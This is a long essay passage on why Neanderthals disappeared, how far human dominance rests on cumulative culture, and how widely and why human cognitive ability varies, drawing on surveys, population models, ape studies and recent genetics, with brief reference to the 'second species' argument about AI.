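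Saying that Neanderthals died out because their numbers fell is close to restating that they died out, which is a good reason not to treat demography as a rival to the other causes. But this leaves open whether *Homo sapiens* was more capable. Africa could have had more people simply because it was larger and warmer. If so, the Neanderthals' disadvantage had a cause other than a lack of intelligence.

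Currie and Meneganzin also point out that the long overlap can support the opposite conclusion. Neanderthals persisted for thousands of years, so perhaps *Homo sapiens* needed some new advantage before it could replace them.

### What specialists believe

In *An emerging consensus in palaeoanthropology*, Vaesen, Dusseldorp and Brandt (2021) surveyed 216 researchers, who rated on a scale from 0 to 6 how much each of a list of factors contributed to the Neanderthals' disappearance.

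| Factor | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Small population size | 4.44 |
| Climate | 3.20 |
| Social advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 3.19 |
| Inbreeding | 3.12 |
| Chance swings in births, deaths and sex ratio | 3.03 |
| Epidemics | 2.76 |
| Allee effects | 2.74 |
| Economic advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 2.63 |
| Technological advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 2.60 |
| Cognitive advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 2.19 |
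| Physical advantages of *Homo sapiens* | 1.51 |

The surveyed experts rated cognitive advantages second to last, though their opinions on this varied widely. The ratings were not linked to respondents' attitudes to social hierarchy or the moral standing of animals, which some researchers had suspected of biasing the debate. About 29% of the experts invited by email replied, and others joined through Twitter, so the sample may not represent the field.

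The consensus on demography claimed in the survey's title is overstated. Currie and Meneganzin show that demographic factors lead only because of population size. Without it, the demographic average falls from 3.41 to 2.96, below the 3.08 for environmental factors. Respondents may also have meant different things by "population size", since every extinction involves a population becoming small. The survey does show that few specialists regard superior intelligence as the main explanation. It took place before the 2026 genomes, which might have led respondents to rate inbreeding lower.

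### Findings that could decide between the models

The models make different predictions about what happened in each region.

| Explanation | Neanderthals before *Homo sapiens* arrived | Last Neanderthals with recent *Homo sapiens* ancestors | *Homo sapiens* gains ground, then loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competitive advantage | stable | not required | very unlikely |
| Migration and chance | stable | not required | happens in some cases |
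| Small populations alone | already declining | not required | no prediction |
| Absorption into Neanderthal groups | stable | common | no prediction |

Kolodny and Feldman propose the test in the last column. A strongly superior species should keep growing in number once it is established, whereas a species spreading by chance may grow to half the population of a region and then nearly vanish. The groups at Zlatý kůň and Bacho Kiro fit the second pattern, but nobody knows how numerous they were. In *Exploring Late Pleistocene hominin dispersals, coexistence and extinction with agent-based multi-factor models*, most simulated expansions out of Africa also replaced the Eurasian populations only in part.

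The most useful evidence would be a well-dated series of DNA from cave sediments across Europe, because such DNA can show who used a cave even when no bones survive. If Neanderthals usually vanished from a region before *Homo sapiens* reached it, competition there can't be the reason. Simulations by researchers in Cologne suggest this pattern for Iberia. Ancient Origins' *Model Reveals Extreme Rarity of Encounters Between Neanderthals and Modern Humans* reports that Neanderthals there had already retreated to a few coastal refuges when *Homo sapiens* arrived about 42,000 years ago. For Europe as a whole, though, the decline that Fotiadou and colleagues detected began about 2,500 years after *Homo sapiens* reached the northwest.

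The evidence doesn't establish a single cause, but some explanations have clearly become less likely. Steady genetic decay and the gradual absorption of newcomers into Neanderthal groups both fit the 2026 genomes poorly. The arrival of *Homo sapiens* probably mattered, since Neanderthals had survived many earlier changes of climate. We don't yet know whether *Homo sapiens* had better tools, wider networks or just more people.

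A small advantage would have been enough for *Homo sapiens* to replace the Neanderthals. If its numbers had grown 2% faster than theirs in each generation, it could have gone from a tenth of the combined population to more than 99% in 10,000 years. An advantage of that size need not have involved intelligence or left any trace in skulls or stone tools.

The Neanderthals' disappearance is therefore weak evidence that more intelligent species displace less intelligent ones. Neanderthals and modern humans were too alike for the case to show what a large gap in intelligence would do, and newcomers who were only as intelligent as the Neanderthals could also have replaced them. Bostrom's remark that humans are an intelligent adversary also applies to the Neanderthals, who disappeared anyway. They could have lost their land to people who never set out to take it, through a turnover too slow for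 anyone alive at the time to notice.

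## How far human dominance rests on culture

*Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, but nearly all its population growth has come in the last 12,000 years or so, since people began to farm. The early figures in this table are rough estimates because there were no censuses at the time.

| Date | Share of the species' history already over | World population |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 years ago | 96% | a few million |
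| 2,000 years ago | 99.3% | 200–300 million |
| 1800 | 99.9% | about 1 billion |
| Today | 100% | 8.3 billion |

Human power over other species started to grow somewhat earlier. Large mammals declined worldwide mostly in the last 76,000 years, the final quarter of human history as a species. Humans gained control over most of the land much later. People and their livestock now far outweigh all wild mammals, but 12,000 years ago there was hardly any livestock.

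Brains did not grow over this period, judging by the skulls in Kochiyama's study, but they did change shape, with skulls becoming rounder until some time between 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. A change in the brain's organization might therefore have helped people spread across Eurasia and hunt its large animals.

A change in the brain is a poor explanation for the start of farming. People invented farming independently in the Middle East, China, New Guinea and the Americas, after their ancestors had lived apart for tens of thousands of years, so the same change would have had to appear separately in each population at about the same time. The end of the last Ice Age explains the timing better, but the climate was also warm about 125,000 years ago, and nobody is known to have farmed then. By 12,000 years ago, people probably knew a great deal more about plants, animals and tools than they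 had during that earlier warm period.

### Knowledge that builds up

Cumulative culture is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one individual could invent. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) gives the example of the bone-tipped arrows of Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which took 14 steps, seven tools, four kinds of wood and six other materials to make. Chimpanzees also learn skills from each other, such as cracking nuts with stones. Biologists disagree about whether any other animal's culture accumulates, but no other species makes anything that depends on so many earlier inventions.

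In *The Secret of Our Success*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that culture and brains drove each other's growth. Once a group knows how to cook, hunt and make tools, individuals who learn these skills well leave more offspring. Selection then favours larger brains and better learning from others, which allow the group to build up more knowledge.

It is hard to explain how this feedback started. A large brain isn't worth its energy if there is little to learn, and little knowledge can build up without large brains. Henrich suggests that living on the ground helped human ancestors overcome this problem. It freed their hands for tools, and predators forced them into larger groups, where they saw more of what others were doing. Pair bonds and wider family ties then provided more help with slow-growing children. Henrich admits that this part of the account is speculative.

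If culture and larger brains each helped produce the other, they aren't fully separate causes of human dominance. But the brain had reached about its present size by the time *Homo sapiens* appeared, while knowledge has kept building up since.

### Apes and toddlers

If people owe their abilities mainly to culture, they should be born unusually good at learning from others, but not necessarily better than apes at everything else. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. Ten tasks were about the physical world and six were about other individuals. The table gives average scores and four of the tasks.

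| Task | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Pointing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

In a study by Herrmann and colleagues, children matched chimpanzees on physical tasks and scored about twice as high on social ones. The researchers concluded that humans have specialized skills for taking part in a culture, because a general advantage in intelligence would have shown up equally in both kinds of task.

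Children did better than chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, so the tie on physical tasks is less clear than it looks. Chimpanzees did better only on the stick task, which each participant tried once. Without it, the children's average for cause and effect would be 80%, against 63% for the chimpanzees. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that the distinctively human skill may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The social gap also depends a good deal on the copying task. Without that task, the averages would be about 69% for children and 49% for chimpanzees.

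*Thinking as a Hobby* (2008), a personal blog, objects that the experimenters talked to the children during the tests. The blogger guesses that the children would have done much worse in silence. The experimenters were also human, which could have put the apes at a disadvantage. Herrmann and colleagues reply that earlier studies with the same social tasks found no significant difference when an ape took the human's place, and that the children were shyer than the apes. Neither point answers the objection about talking to the children.

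The two groups also differed in age. The chimpanzees averaged ten years old, while the children had years of brain growth ahead of them. Human adults would beat adult chimpanzees at almost any reasoning task, but the study can't show how much of that lead comes from schooling and how much from brain development.

### Copying errors and the number of learners

Cumulative culture also depends on how many people share a skill. In Henrich's model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. Most of them do worse than the expert, but a few do better through luck or experiment. With more learners, the best of them is likely to be better, and the next generation copies that person. The average skill changes in each generation by:

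change in average skill = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, and β is how widely the learners' results vary. Skill improves over time only if the number of learners is above a threshold:

N > e^(α/β − 0.577)

A skill that is harder to copy has a higher ratio of α to β. If the ratio is 7, a population needs about 620 learners to keep the skill from declining. At 8 it needs about 1,670, and at 9 about 4,550. A population that shrinks from 4,000 learners to 800 can therefore keep improving its simpler skills while losing its harder ones.

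In Henrich's extension of the model, learners sometimes copy their parents instead of the best person. This slows the change but does not change the threshold.

Henrich uses the model to explain the effect of population size, but individual ability matters at least as much in it. If the ratio for a skill is 8, learners who lost half as much in copying would need only 31 people to sustain it, while learners who lost twice as much would need about 5 million. Each doubling of the population raises the highest ratio it can sustain by only 0.69. If apes lose much more in copying than people do, no realistic number of apes could build up a complex technology.

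### The Tasmanian case

Henrich developed the model to explain what happened in Tasmania. People walked there from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut the island off between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there. Henrich leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different crafts, which gives about 800 learners for each skill.

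Tasmanians then had about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal people on the other side of the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and spear-throwers. At Rocky Cape in Tasmania, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools later disappeared. Fish bones also disappeared from the island's sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Stone tools, which are simpler to make, improved slightly.

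Some archaeologists think that Tasmanians gave these things up because they were not worth the trouble in a cold maritime climate. Henrich replies that the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a colder place and ate similar food, yet used bows, fishing nets, barbed spears and sewn clothing. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and were in contact with larger groups to the north.

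Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject this account. They argue that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Tasmanians went on making harder things, such as woven baskets, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, and had elaborate songs and stories. The fish bones may have come from the stomachs of butchered seals, though Henrich points out that seal bones continue in the later layers while fish bones do not.

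The two sides even disagree about the canoes, which Vaesen and colleagues call seaworthy and Henrich describes as crude rafts that women sometimes had to tow by swimming alongside.

In *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues defended the model but left the Tasmanian evidence for another paper, saying that little in the theory depends on it. That seems right, and the Tasmanian evidence supports the model only weakly. If bone points were easy to make, a shortage of experts can't explain why they disappeared. Many of the other missing tools may never have existed on the island, so their absence shows a difference from the mainland but doesn't show that Tasmanians lost them.

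### Tests in the field and the laboratory

Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies of real societies that compared population size with at least one other possible influence on the complexity of tools or culture. Two of them, one covering ten groups in Oceania and the other 45 small-scale farming or herding societies, found that larger populations had more complex tools. The other six found no effect of population size. In four of those six, the only influence was environmental risk, such as the danger of a failed hunt in a harsh place, where people need more reliable tools.

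Henrich and colleagues object that most of the negative studies used census figures, whereas the model concerns the number of people who share information. A band of 50 that trades with a dozen neighbouring bands can learn from hundreds of people. The objection is fair, but it makes the theory hard to test, because researchers rarely know who learned from whom. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* reports a simulation covering the last 120,000 years, in which scattered groups kept their complex skills through bad periods as long as they picked up skills from distant groups at least as fast as they lost them.

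The studies that find a correlation between population size and tool complexity have a problem too, because complex tools could cause populations to grow. Read and Andersson (2019), in *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution*, argue that if the evidence supports either direction of causation, it supports this one, since better technology lets more people live on the same land. Both effects could operate together, and a simple correlation can't separate them.

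Experiments can isolate the effect of group size because the researchers set it. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* reports that when Maxime Derex and his colleagues had 366 students design virtual tools, larger groups did better. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes another experiment, by Muthukrishna and colleagues, in which learners who could watch five people did markedly better at tasks such as tying complex knots than learners who could watch only one.

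Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, got the opposite result with 543 people making paper planes. Each person studied one, two or four planes from the previous generation and then built a new one. When people studied only one plane, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres over eight generations. With two planes it rose by a negligible 0.22 metres, and with four it fell by 0.23 metres.

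Participants had to study every plane they were shown, including the bad ones, and those who saw more planes copied them less accurately. Fay (2019), *When do Larger Populations Enhance Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, describes a follow-up in which larger populations helped only when each learner viewed a single model. So a larger population is useful if learners have a way to ignore most of its members.

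In *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, Derex, Edmiston and colleagues (2024) asked 570 students to invent virtual tools and use them to build totem poles. Groups of four outscored pairs. But individuals who came back for four 25-minute sessions did better than chains of four people who each had one session and inherited the previous person's notes. In the last session, people in the chains spent 8.7 minutes recreating what they had inherited, while the returning individuals needed 3.2 minutes.

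A group has no inherent advantage over a single mind with the same total experience. Culture lets people build on what others have learned, which they need to do because nobody lives long enough to invent metalworking, medicine and the steam engine alone. But every generation has to spend years learning what the last one knew.

### Brains that can use culture

Other researchers put more weight on the individual brain. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that humans evolved to live by reasoning about cause and effect, and that language and cooperation made this reasoning more useful. The best evidence for an inborn difference comes from apes that grew up among people. In 1931 Winthrop and Luella Kellogg began raising a young chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son, and continued for nine months. Gua learned to obey many spoken commands but never learned to speak.

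Speech is an unfair test of apes because they lack the vocal control for it. Kanzi, a bonobo, did much better with symbols on a keyboard. He also understood many spoken English sentences and learned to strike sharp flakes from stone. But no ape raised among people has mastered anything like an ordinary child's range of skills, let alone improved those skills and passed them on. The apes in Herrmann's study had also grown up in close contact with people, yet they copied the demonstrated solution only about a tenth of the time.

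Human culture therefore needs a brain that can absorb it. This doesn't show that the brain would achieve much without culture. Herrmann and colleagues expect that a child who grew up outside any human culture would develop few distinctively human mental skills. The inborn advantage could be better reasoning, better copying, language or a stronger wish to do what others do, and the evidence doesn't settle which.

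### What each account explains

We can't attribute a fixed percentage of human dominance to brains and the rest to culture, because neither would have produced it alone. But we can ask which one differs between two particular populations.

Early *Homo sapiens* differed from chimpanzees in both brain and culture, and had modest power over other species. People today have brains about the same size as those of early humans but vastly more power. Accumulated knowledge, and the larger populations it can feed, must account for most of that increase. Inborn capacity explains why humans rather than chimpanzees could begin to accumulate that knowledge.

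Conflicts between human groups also suggest that dominance rests on culture. British colonists settled in Tasmania in 1803 and within about 30 years had taken nearly all of the island from its people, through killing, disease and forced removal. The colonists had guns, ships and a populous empire behind them, and there is no good reason to think they were born more intelligent than the people they displaced.

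A small inborn difference could still have mattered enormously at the start. In Henrich's model, a population of 800 learners slowly improves a skill if the ratio of α to β is 7, but slowly loses it if the ratio is 7.5. Two species that differed slightly in how well they copied could therefore end up with very different levels of skill. This fits Bostrom's claim that a modest advantage in general intelligence led to a huge one in power. The next modest advantage might not have the same effect, because humans are already past the point where knowledge starts to build up.

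According to the second species argument, humans dominate other animals because they are more cognitively capable. That is true of humanity as a whole, but much less obviously true of one person. Someone alone in a forest, without tools or training, has no power over the gorillas there. Governments, companies and farming communities do, and their capability depends on how many people they include, how well those people share what they know and how much they inherited from earlier generations. The "intelligence" in the argument may therefore be a property of groups.

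On that reading, to gain the same position over humanity, an AI would have to outdo large numbers of people working together with their libraries and machines, not just be cleverer than any individual person. But it could use the same libraries, and artificial systems can pass on what they learn with far less loss than the students building totem poles did.

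## How much people differ in cognitive ability and what sets the spread

Yudkowsky draws intelligence as a line, with the "village idiot" and Einstein at almost the same point. He claims that the two are close together and that both are far below what a mind could be. The second claim could be true even if the first is false. He writes on Read the Sequences that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart, and that the far right of the line belongs to something like a "Jupiter Brain", a computer the size of a planet. He also thinks evolution designed the brain poorly, since people need trillions of firing synapses to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

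The first claim rests on the similarity of human brains. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that a mouse also has a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so judging by brain parts alone would put a mouse next to Einstein too. Another objection there was that intelligence isn't a single number and so can't be shown on a line.

### A scale with no zero

IQ scores rank people but don't measure the distance between them. Test makers compare a person's answers with those of other people of the same age, then convert the rank into a score on a bell curve. On the Wechsler tests the average is 100 and the standard deviation is 15, so 68% of people score between 85 and 115, as *Intelligence quotient scores among early-treated phenylketonuria patients* explains. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people. It doesn't show by how much, just as coming second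 in a race doesn't show how far behind the winner a runner was.

An IQ of 140 is not twice an IQ of 70, because the average of 100 is a convention chosen by test makers. Among 1,000 people, the second-lowest and second-highest scorers would have IQs of about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If test makers had set the average at 1,000 and kept the same standard deviation, the same two people would score about 957 and 1,043, a ratio of 1.09, with no difference in their minds.

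Yudkowsky and Hofstadter could therefore agree on every fact about Einstein and still draw different diagrams. Einstein may have been only slightly more intelligent than other physicists, if discoveries depend very steeply on intelligence, or vastly more intelligent, if discoveries rise in proportion to it. Both descriptions fit his record of discoveries, and nobody can choose between them without a unit of intelligence.

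### Measures that have units

In *The Range of Human Capacities* (1935), the psychologist David Wechsler, who later designed the Wechsler intelligence tests, looked for abilities that could be measured in real units. According to a review by William Stephenson, Wechsler collected about 90 sets of measurements, each covering between 200 and nearly 100,000 people. For each set, he divided the value for the 999th person in every 1,000 by the value for the 2nd, leaving out the lowest and highest because extreme values are unreliable. Most of the ratios were between about 1.2 and 3.

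Stephenson replied that the range depends on what counts as a unit. On an entrance test at University College London, the 2nd-lowest score was 50 and the 999th was 400, a ratio of 8 to 1. Slow students finished hardly any questions in two hours, so a longer test would have spread the scores further. He thought the ratio could reach the hundreds in a broader group.

AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* lists some larger gaps, including one from a 1957 study by William Shockley. In that study, the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive ones.

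| Measure | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Height | 1.28 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Learning a substitution code | 3.81 |
| Timed entrance test | 8 |
| Scientific output within a laboratory | 10 or more |

Wechsler compared a capacity to a volume, such as the amount of air a person's lungs can hold. The psychologist Eric Turkheimer disagrees with Wechsler's conclusion in Genetics and Human Agency's *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*. A doctor can measure lung capacity in litres, but nobody has found a comparable unit for intelligence, and the number of cards someone can sort in a minute is a poor substitute.

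Digit span, the longest string of digits that someone can repeat after hearing it once, has a true zero and a natural unit, so people's scores can be compared as ratios. Most adults manage between five and nine digits, so the top of this range is less than twice the bottom. But in an experiment that ended in 1980, a student with an ordinary memory practised for more than 200 hours and reached about 80 digits, partly by treating groups of digits as running times. Most of the possible range therefore came from a technique that anyone with enough patience could have learned.

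Chess ratings have no true zero, but the gaps between them have a definite meaning. In the Elo system, a player rated D points above an opponent should on average score this share of the points:

expected share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−D/400))

In chess, a player with a 400-point rating lead is expected to score ten game points for every one the weaker player scores. AI Impacts puts beginners at a rating of about 800 and the world champion at about 2,800. If the formula held over a gap that large, the champion would score 100,000 game points for every one the beginner scored. Much of the gap also comes from training, since everyone has to learn chess.

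Small differences in ability can also produce large differences in output when a job needs several skills at once. Suppose publishing a paper takes eight steps, and one researcher is a third better than another at each of them. If the advantages multiply, the better researcher will publish about ten times as much, since (4/3)^8 ≈ 10. Wechsler similarly believed that the capacities of geniuses were only slightly greater than those of other able people.

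AI Impacts concludes that the human range is wide compared with the space below it, because people's performance on most tasks extends down to nothing. That is true but a weak argument, because if some people can't do a task at all, the human range will run from zero to the human record, however low the record is. The choice of task also matters. Only people play chess and do physics, and people would probably look much more alike on a task that mice can also do, such as finding a way through a maze. AI Impacts acknowledges that the gaps between people may reflect training or a mixture of separate skills as well as general ability.

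Humans are nearly identical by some measures and very different by others, so we can't judge whether the diagram is right without knowing which measure its line represents.

### What holds the variation in place

The total genetic distance between two people tells us almost nothing about how far apart they are in ability. Two people differ at about one in every 1,000 positions in their DNA, and a person and a chimpanzee at about one in 100, according to *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (Hsu, 2014). Those figures fit Yudkowsky's diagram, but two people of equal ability also differ at about one position in 1,000. Hsu, a physicist, compared pairs of people who differed at roughly 261,000 of the positions he checked. He estimated that each extra standard deviation between them in ability went with only about 40 more differences, which was less than the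 statistical noise.

Sexual reproduction explains why people's brains follow the same plan. When eggs and sperm form, recombination reshuffles the parent's DNA, which breaks up combinations of gene variants. If a new brain structure needed ten variants working together, each with a frequency of 10%, only one egg or sperm in ten billion would carry all ten, so the structure would hardly ever reach the next generation intact. The variants that persist mostly work alone, each making some shared part of the brain slightly better or worse.

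Recombination also keeps most people near the average. In an example from Hsu, 10,000 variants each lower ability slightly and have a frequency of 10%. The average person carries 1,000 of them. The number varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 30, so nearly everyone carries between 900 and 1,100, although any number from 0 to 10,000 is possible.

Selection limits the spread further. Stabilizing selection favours the middle of a range over both ends, as it did with birth weight when very small and very large babies were both more likely to die. It could also act on the brain, since extra brain tissue has drawbacks, as breeding experiments on guppies showed. If more intelligence had always been better, selection should have removed most of the variants that lower it.

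Yet plenty of variation remains, even though people with higher cognitive ability tend to do better on several components of fitness. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* (2014) proposes that new mutations keep replacing the variants that selection removes. Geneticists call this mutation–selection balance, and the usual approximation is:

q ≈ u ÷ (h × s)

Here q is the frequency of harmful versions of a gene, as a share of all copies of that gene in the population. The mutation rate u is the chance that a working copy turns into a harmful one in a single generation. The selection coefficient s is the fraction of its fitness that an individual with two harmful copies loses, and the dominance coefficient h is the share of that loss that one copy causes. Mutation adds about u to the frequency in each generation and selection takes away about h × s × q, so q stops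 changing when the two are equal. (The approximation fails if one copy does no harm, because h is then zero.)

If u is one in 100,000 and a single harmful copy reduces fitness by 1%, q is 0.1%. Suppose 10,000 genes affect the brain in this way. Everyone has two copies of nearly every gene, so the average person carries 2 × 10,000 × 0.001, or 20, harmful copies. If a single copy reduced fitness by only 0.01%, the average person would carry about 2,000. The same mutation rate can therefore leave a population with a few seriously harmful variants or many mild ones.

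As expected, genetic variants that are likely to be more damaging are more often rare. *Contribution of rare whole-genome sequencing variants to plasma protein levels* sorted variants by how damaging they were likely to be. About 50% of the mildest group were rare, compared with 95% of the most damaging group.

### How far the range could extend

The spread of ability in a population can be small compared with what its genes could produce. To see why, suppose that people carry m harmful variants on average, that each lowers ability by the same amount a, and that the effects simply add up. Chance makes the number of variants vary from person to person with a standard deviation of about √m, so they produce a variance in ability of a² × m. If ability is in units of the population's standard deviation, the total variance is 1. Suppose these variants produce half of it:

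a² × m = 0.5, so a = √(0.5 ÷ m)

Someone with none of the variants would then exceed the average by:

m × a = √(0.5 × m)

| Harmful variants per person (m) | Loss from each, in IQ points | Gain from removing all of them, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.4 | 3 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 0.24 | 32 |

The population has the same bell curve and the same share of variance from harmful variants in all three rows, but the possible gain differs tenfold. If people carried 20 harmful variants on average, about 17 of the 8.3 billion people alive would have none by chance, but if they carried 2,000, the person with the fewest would still have about 1,700. We therefore can't infer much about the possible range of ability from the range we observe.

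Hsu takes this argument further. He puts John von Neumann, a mathematician whose quickness astonished other great scientists, at perhaps six standard deviations above average, and estimates that existing variants could raise ability by about 100. But he doesn't account for how common the variants are. In his own example the average person carries 1,000 harmful variants, and the formula above gives a gain of 22 standard deviations.

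Breeders have achieved changes of this size in other traits. After more than 100 generations of selection for oil content in maize, the high and low strains differed by about 32 standard deviations of the original population. Wild chickens lay roughly one egg a month, Hsu notes, while farm chickens lay almost one a day, which is probably more than any wild chicken in history.

Those examples show that simple addition can work well beyond the natural range, but there are good reasons to doubt it would hold for intelligence. Hsu points out that addition works well within a population partly because harmful variants are rare. Most differences between two people involve one variant at a time, so interactions between variants seldom matter. That also means the data can't show what would happen in someone who lacked thousands of harmful variants at once. Repairing the first few might help a great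 deal, but repairing the rest might hardly help if something else had begun to limit intelligence.

Height shows how such a limit might arise. Men's heights have a standard deviation of about 7 centimetres, so a man 32 standard deviations above average would be about four metres tall. With the same proportions, he would weigh nearly 12 times as much as an average man, but his bones would have only about five times the cross-section. Brains are limited by energy, heat and the speed of signals. Some variants that lower intelligence may also protect against disease or save energy, and removing them would lose those benefits. An IQ 32 standard deviations above average would be 580, and nobody could write a test to measure it.

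### What geneticists have found

Heritability is the share of the variation in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. It depends on how much people's environments differ, and estimates for cognitive ability also depend on the method used.

| Method | Heritability |
|---|---|
| Twins, in infancy | about 20% |
| Twins, in adulthood | about 60% |
| Relatives in the UK Biobank | 41% |
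| Whole genomes of unrelated people | 33% |
| Common variants only | 20% |
| Rare variants in protein-coding DNA only | 1% |

The two middle figures come from *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The other four come from studies cited in *Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026).

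Twin studies compare identical twins, who share nearly all their DNA, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the DNA that varies. If identical twins are much more alike in ability, researchers attribute the extra similarity to genes. This inference is unreliable if identical twins also have more similar environments, but studies of adopted children also suggest that genes influence ability. In data that Hsu quotes, IQ correlated at 0.77 for identical twins who grew up apart and at only 0.05 for unrelated children who grew up together.

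Wainschtein and colleagues estimated heritability without using twins. They analysed the complete genomes of 347,630 unrelated people of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, and tested whether pairs who happened to share slightly more DNA were also more alike on 34 traits, including scores on a short reasoning test. For comparison, they estimated heritability from relatives in the same database.

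People from the same part of Britain share slightly more DNA and may also have gone to similar schools, so an effect of schooling can look genetic. The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered* reports that heritability estimates for education and reasoning scores fell from 48–61% to 32–34% after the team corrected for ancestry and birthplace. The same corrections made essentially no difference to the estimate for height.

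In his newsletter The Infinitesimal, the geneticist Sasha Gusev argues that twin studies overestimate heritability about twofold. Three newer methods put heritability at about 30% on average across many traits, whereas twin studies put it at 50–60%. But in the studies he averages, the two newer methods that best exclude the effects of family environment were not applied to intelligence, so the twofold figure may not hold for it.

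Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won* sets out the opposing case. The reasoning test was so short that its reliability was only 0.61, so about 39% of the variation in scores was noise. Noise can't be heritable, and correcting for it by dividing the 33% estimate by 0.61 gives about 54%. This correction is sound in principle, but it also magnifies any effect of geography or family that remains in the 33%. The post also cites a sibling study that put the heritability of IQ at 75%, though with a wide margin of error. A heritability between one-third and two-thirds for adults in rich countries would fit most of this evidence.

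The environment can change average ability even if heritability is high. Scores on some tests rose by as much as 30 IQ points during the twentieth century, far too fast for genetic change to be the cause. Hsu notes that American adults in 1900 averaged about seven years of schooling, and that heights in Europe rose by almost two standard deviations as diets improved.

The evidence on mutation–selection balance has changed as samples have grown. The 2014 study counted rare protein-changing variants in 1,596 Scots and found no link with cognitive ability in childhood or old age. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) studied 76,783 people. Those with very rare damaging variants in genes where selection usually removes such variants had lower general ability.

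Malawsky and colleagues found the same in 6,495 British children. Variants that probably disable a gene had about three times the effect of those that only alter its protein. The researchers weighted each gene by how strongly selection acts against damage to it, because in the UK Biobank, damage to genes under stronger selection is associated with a larger loss of reasoning ability. Mutation–selection balance predicts this pattern if the variants reduce fitness partly through their effects on the brain, though they could also reduce it in other ways.

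However, rare coding variants explain only about 1% of the variance in cognitive ability among adults. If the average person carried 20 of them, removing them all would raise ability by √(0.01 × 20), or about 0.45 standard deviations. That is about seven IQ points, far below the figures in the earlier table. Any larger gain would have to come from the many variants with smaller effects.

*The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function* reports nearly 4,000 places in the genome where common variants have small effects on cognition. Across the 34 traits Wainschtein and colleagues studied, variants with a frequency of at least 1% accounted for more than three-quarters of the heritability they found in DNA. Education was the exception, as rarer variants accounted for about 43% of its heritability.

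Mutation–selection balance can't explain the common variants by itself. A particular DNA letter mutates about once in 100 million copies per generation. For this balance to keep a harmful variant of one letter at a frequency of 10%, a single copy could reduce fitness by only about one part in ten million. In a population of human size, chance changes a variant's frequency far more than selection that weak. Chance, past migrations and selection that pulls in different directions probably explain most common variants. The worked example attributes half of all variation to harmful mutations, which is therefore too much if it means rare, clearly harmful ones.

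### Selection in the last 10,000 years

Ancient DNA can show whether these variants have become more or less common over time. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and western Asia. They found that variants that predict higher scores on intelligence tests today had become more common over about 10,000 years, by more than migration and chance would explain. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* found a similar rise in 3,244 people from about the past 19,000 years, but no change in a set of variants related to language.

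Selection favored variants that predict higher test scores, higher income and more years of schooling, but this doesn't show that people became more intelligent. Akbari and colleagues caution that nobody could have measured these traits in a society without writing. The variants overlap heavily with ones that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism. The team found no sign of selection on variants that affect brain volume. In Iceland over the last century, selection instead made variants that predict more schooling less common.

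Some writers have used the result to argue that human populations differ in inborn intelligence. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) argues that the evidence is against this claim by the standards of the geneticists who developed the methods. The original study tracked changes over time within one region, so it can't be used to rank that region against others. It also doesn't show how much ability changed, because the same variants may have had different effects on people who farmed with hand tools and never took a test.

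Ancient DNA suggests that the spread in cognitive ability isn't in perfect balance. Selection can shift the average by changing how common thousands of existing variants are, without producing a new kind of brain.

### Worse copies and better designs

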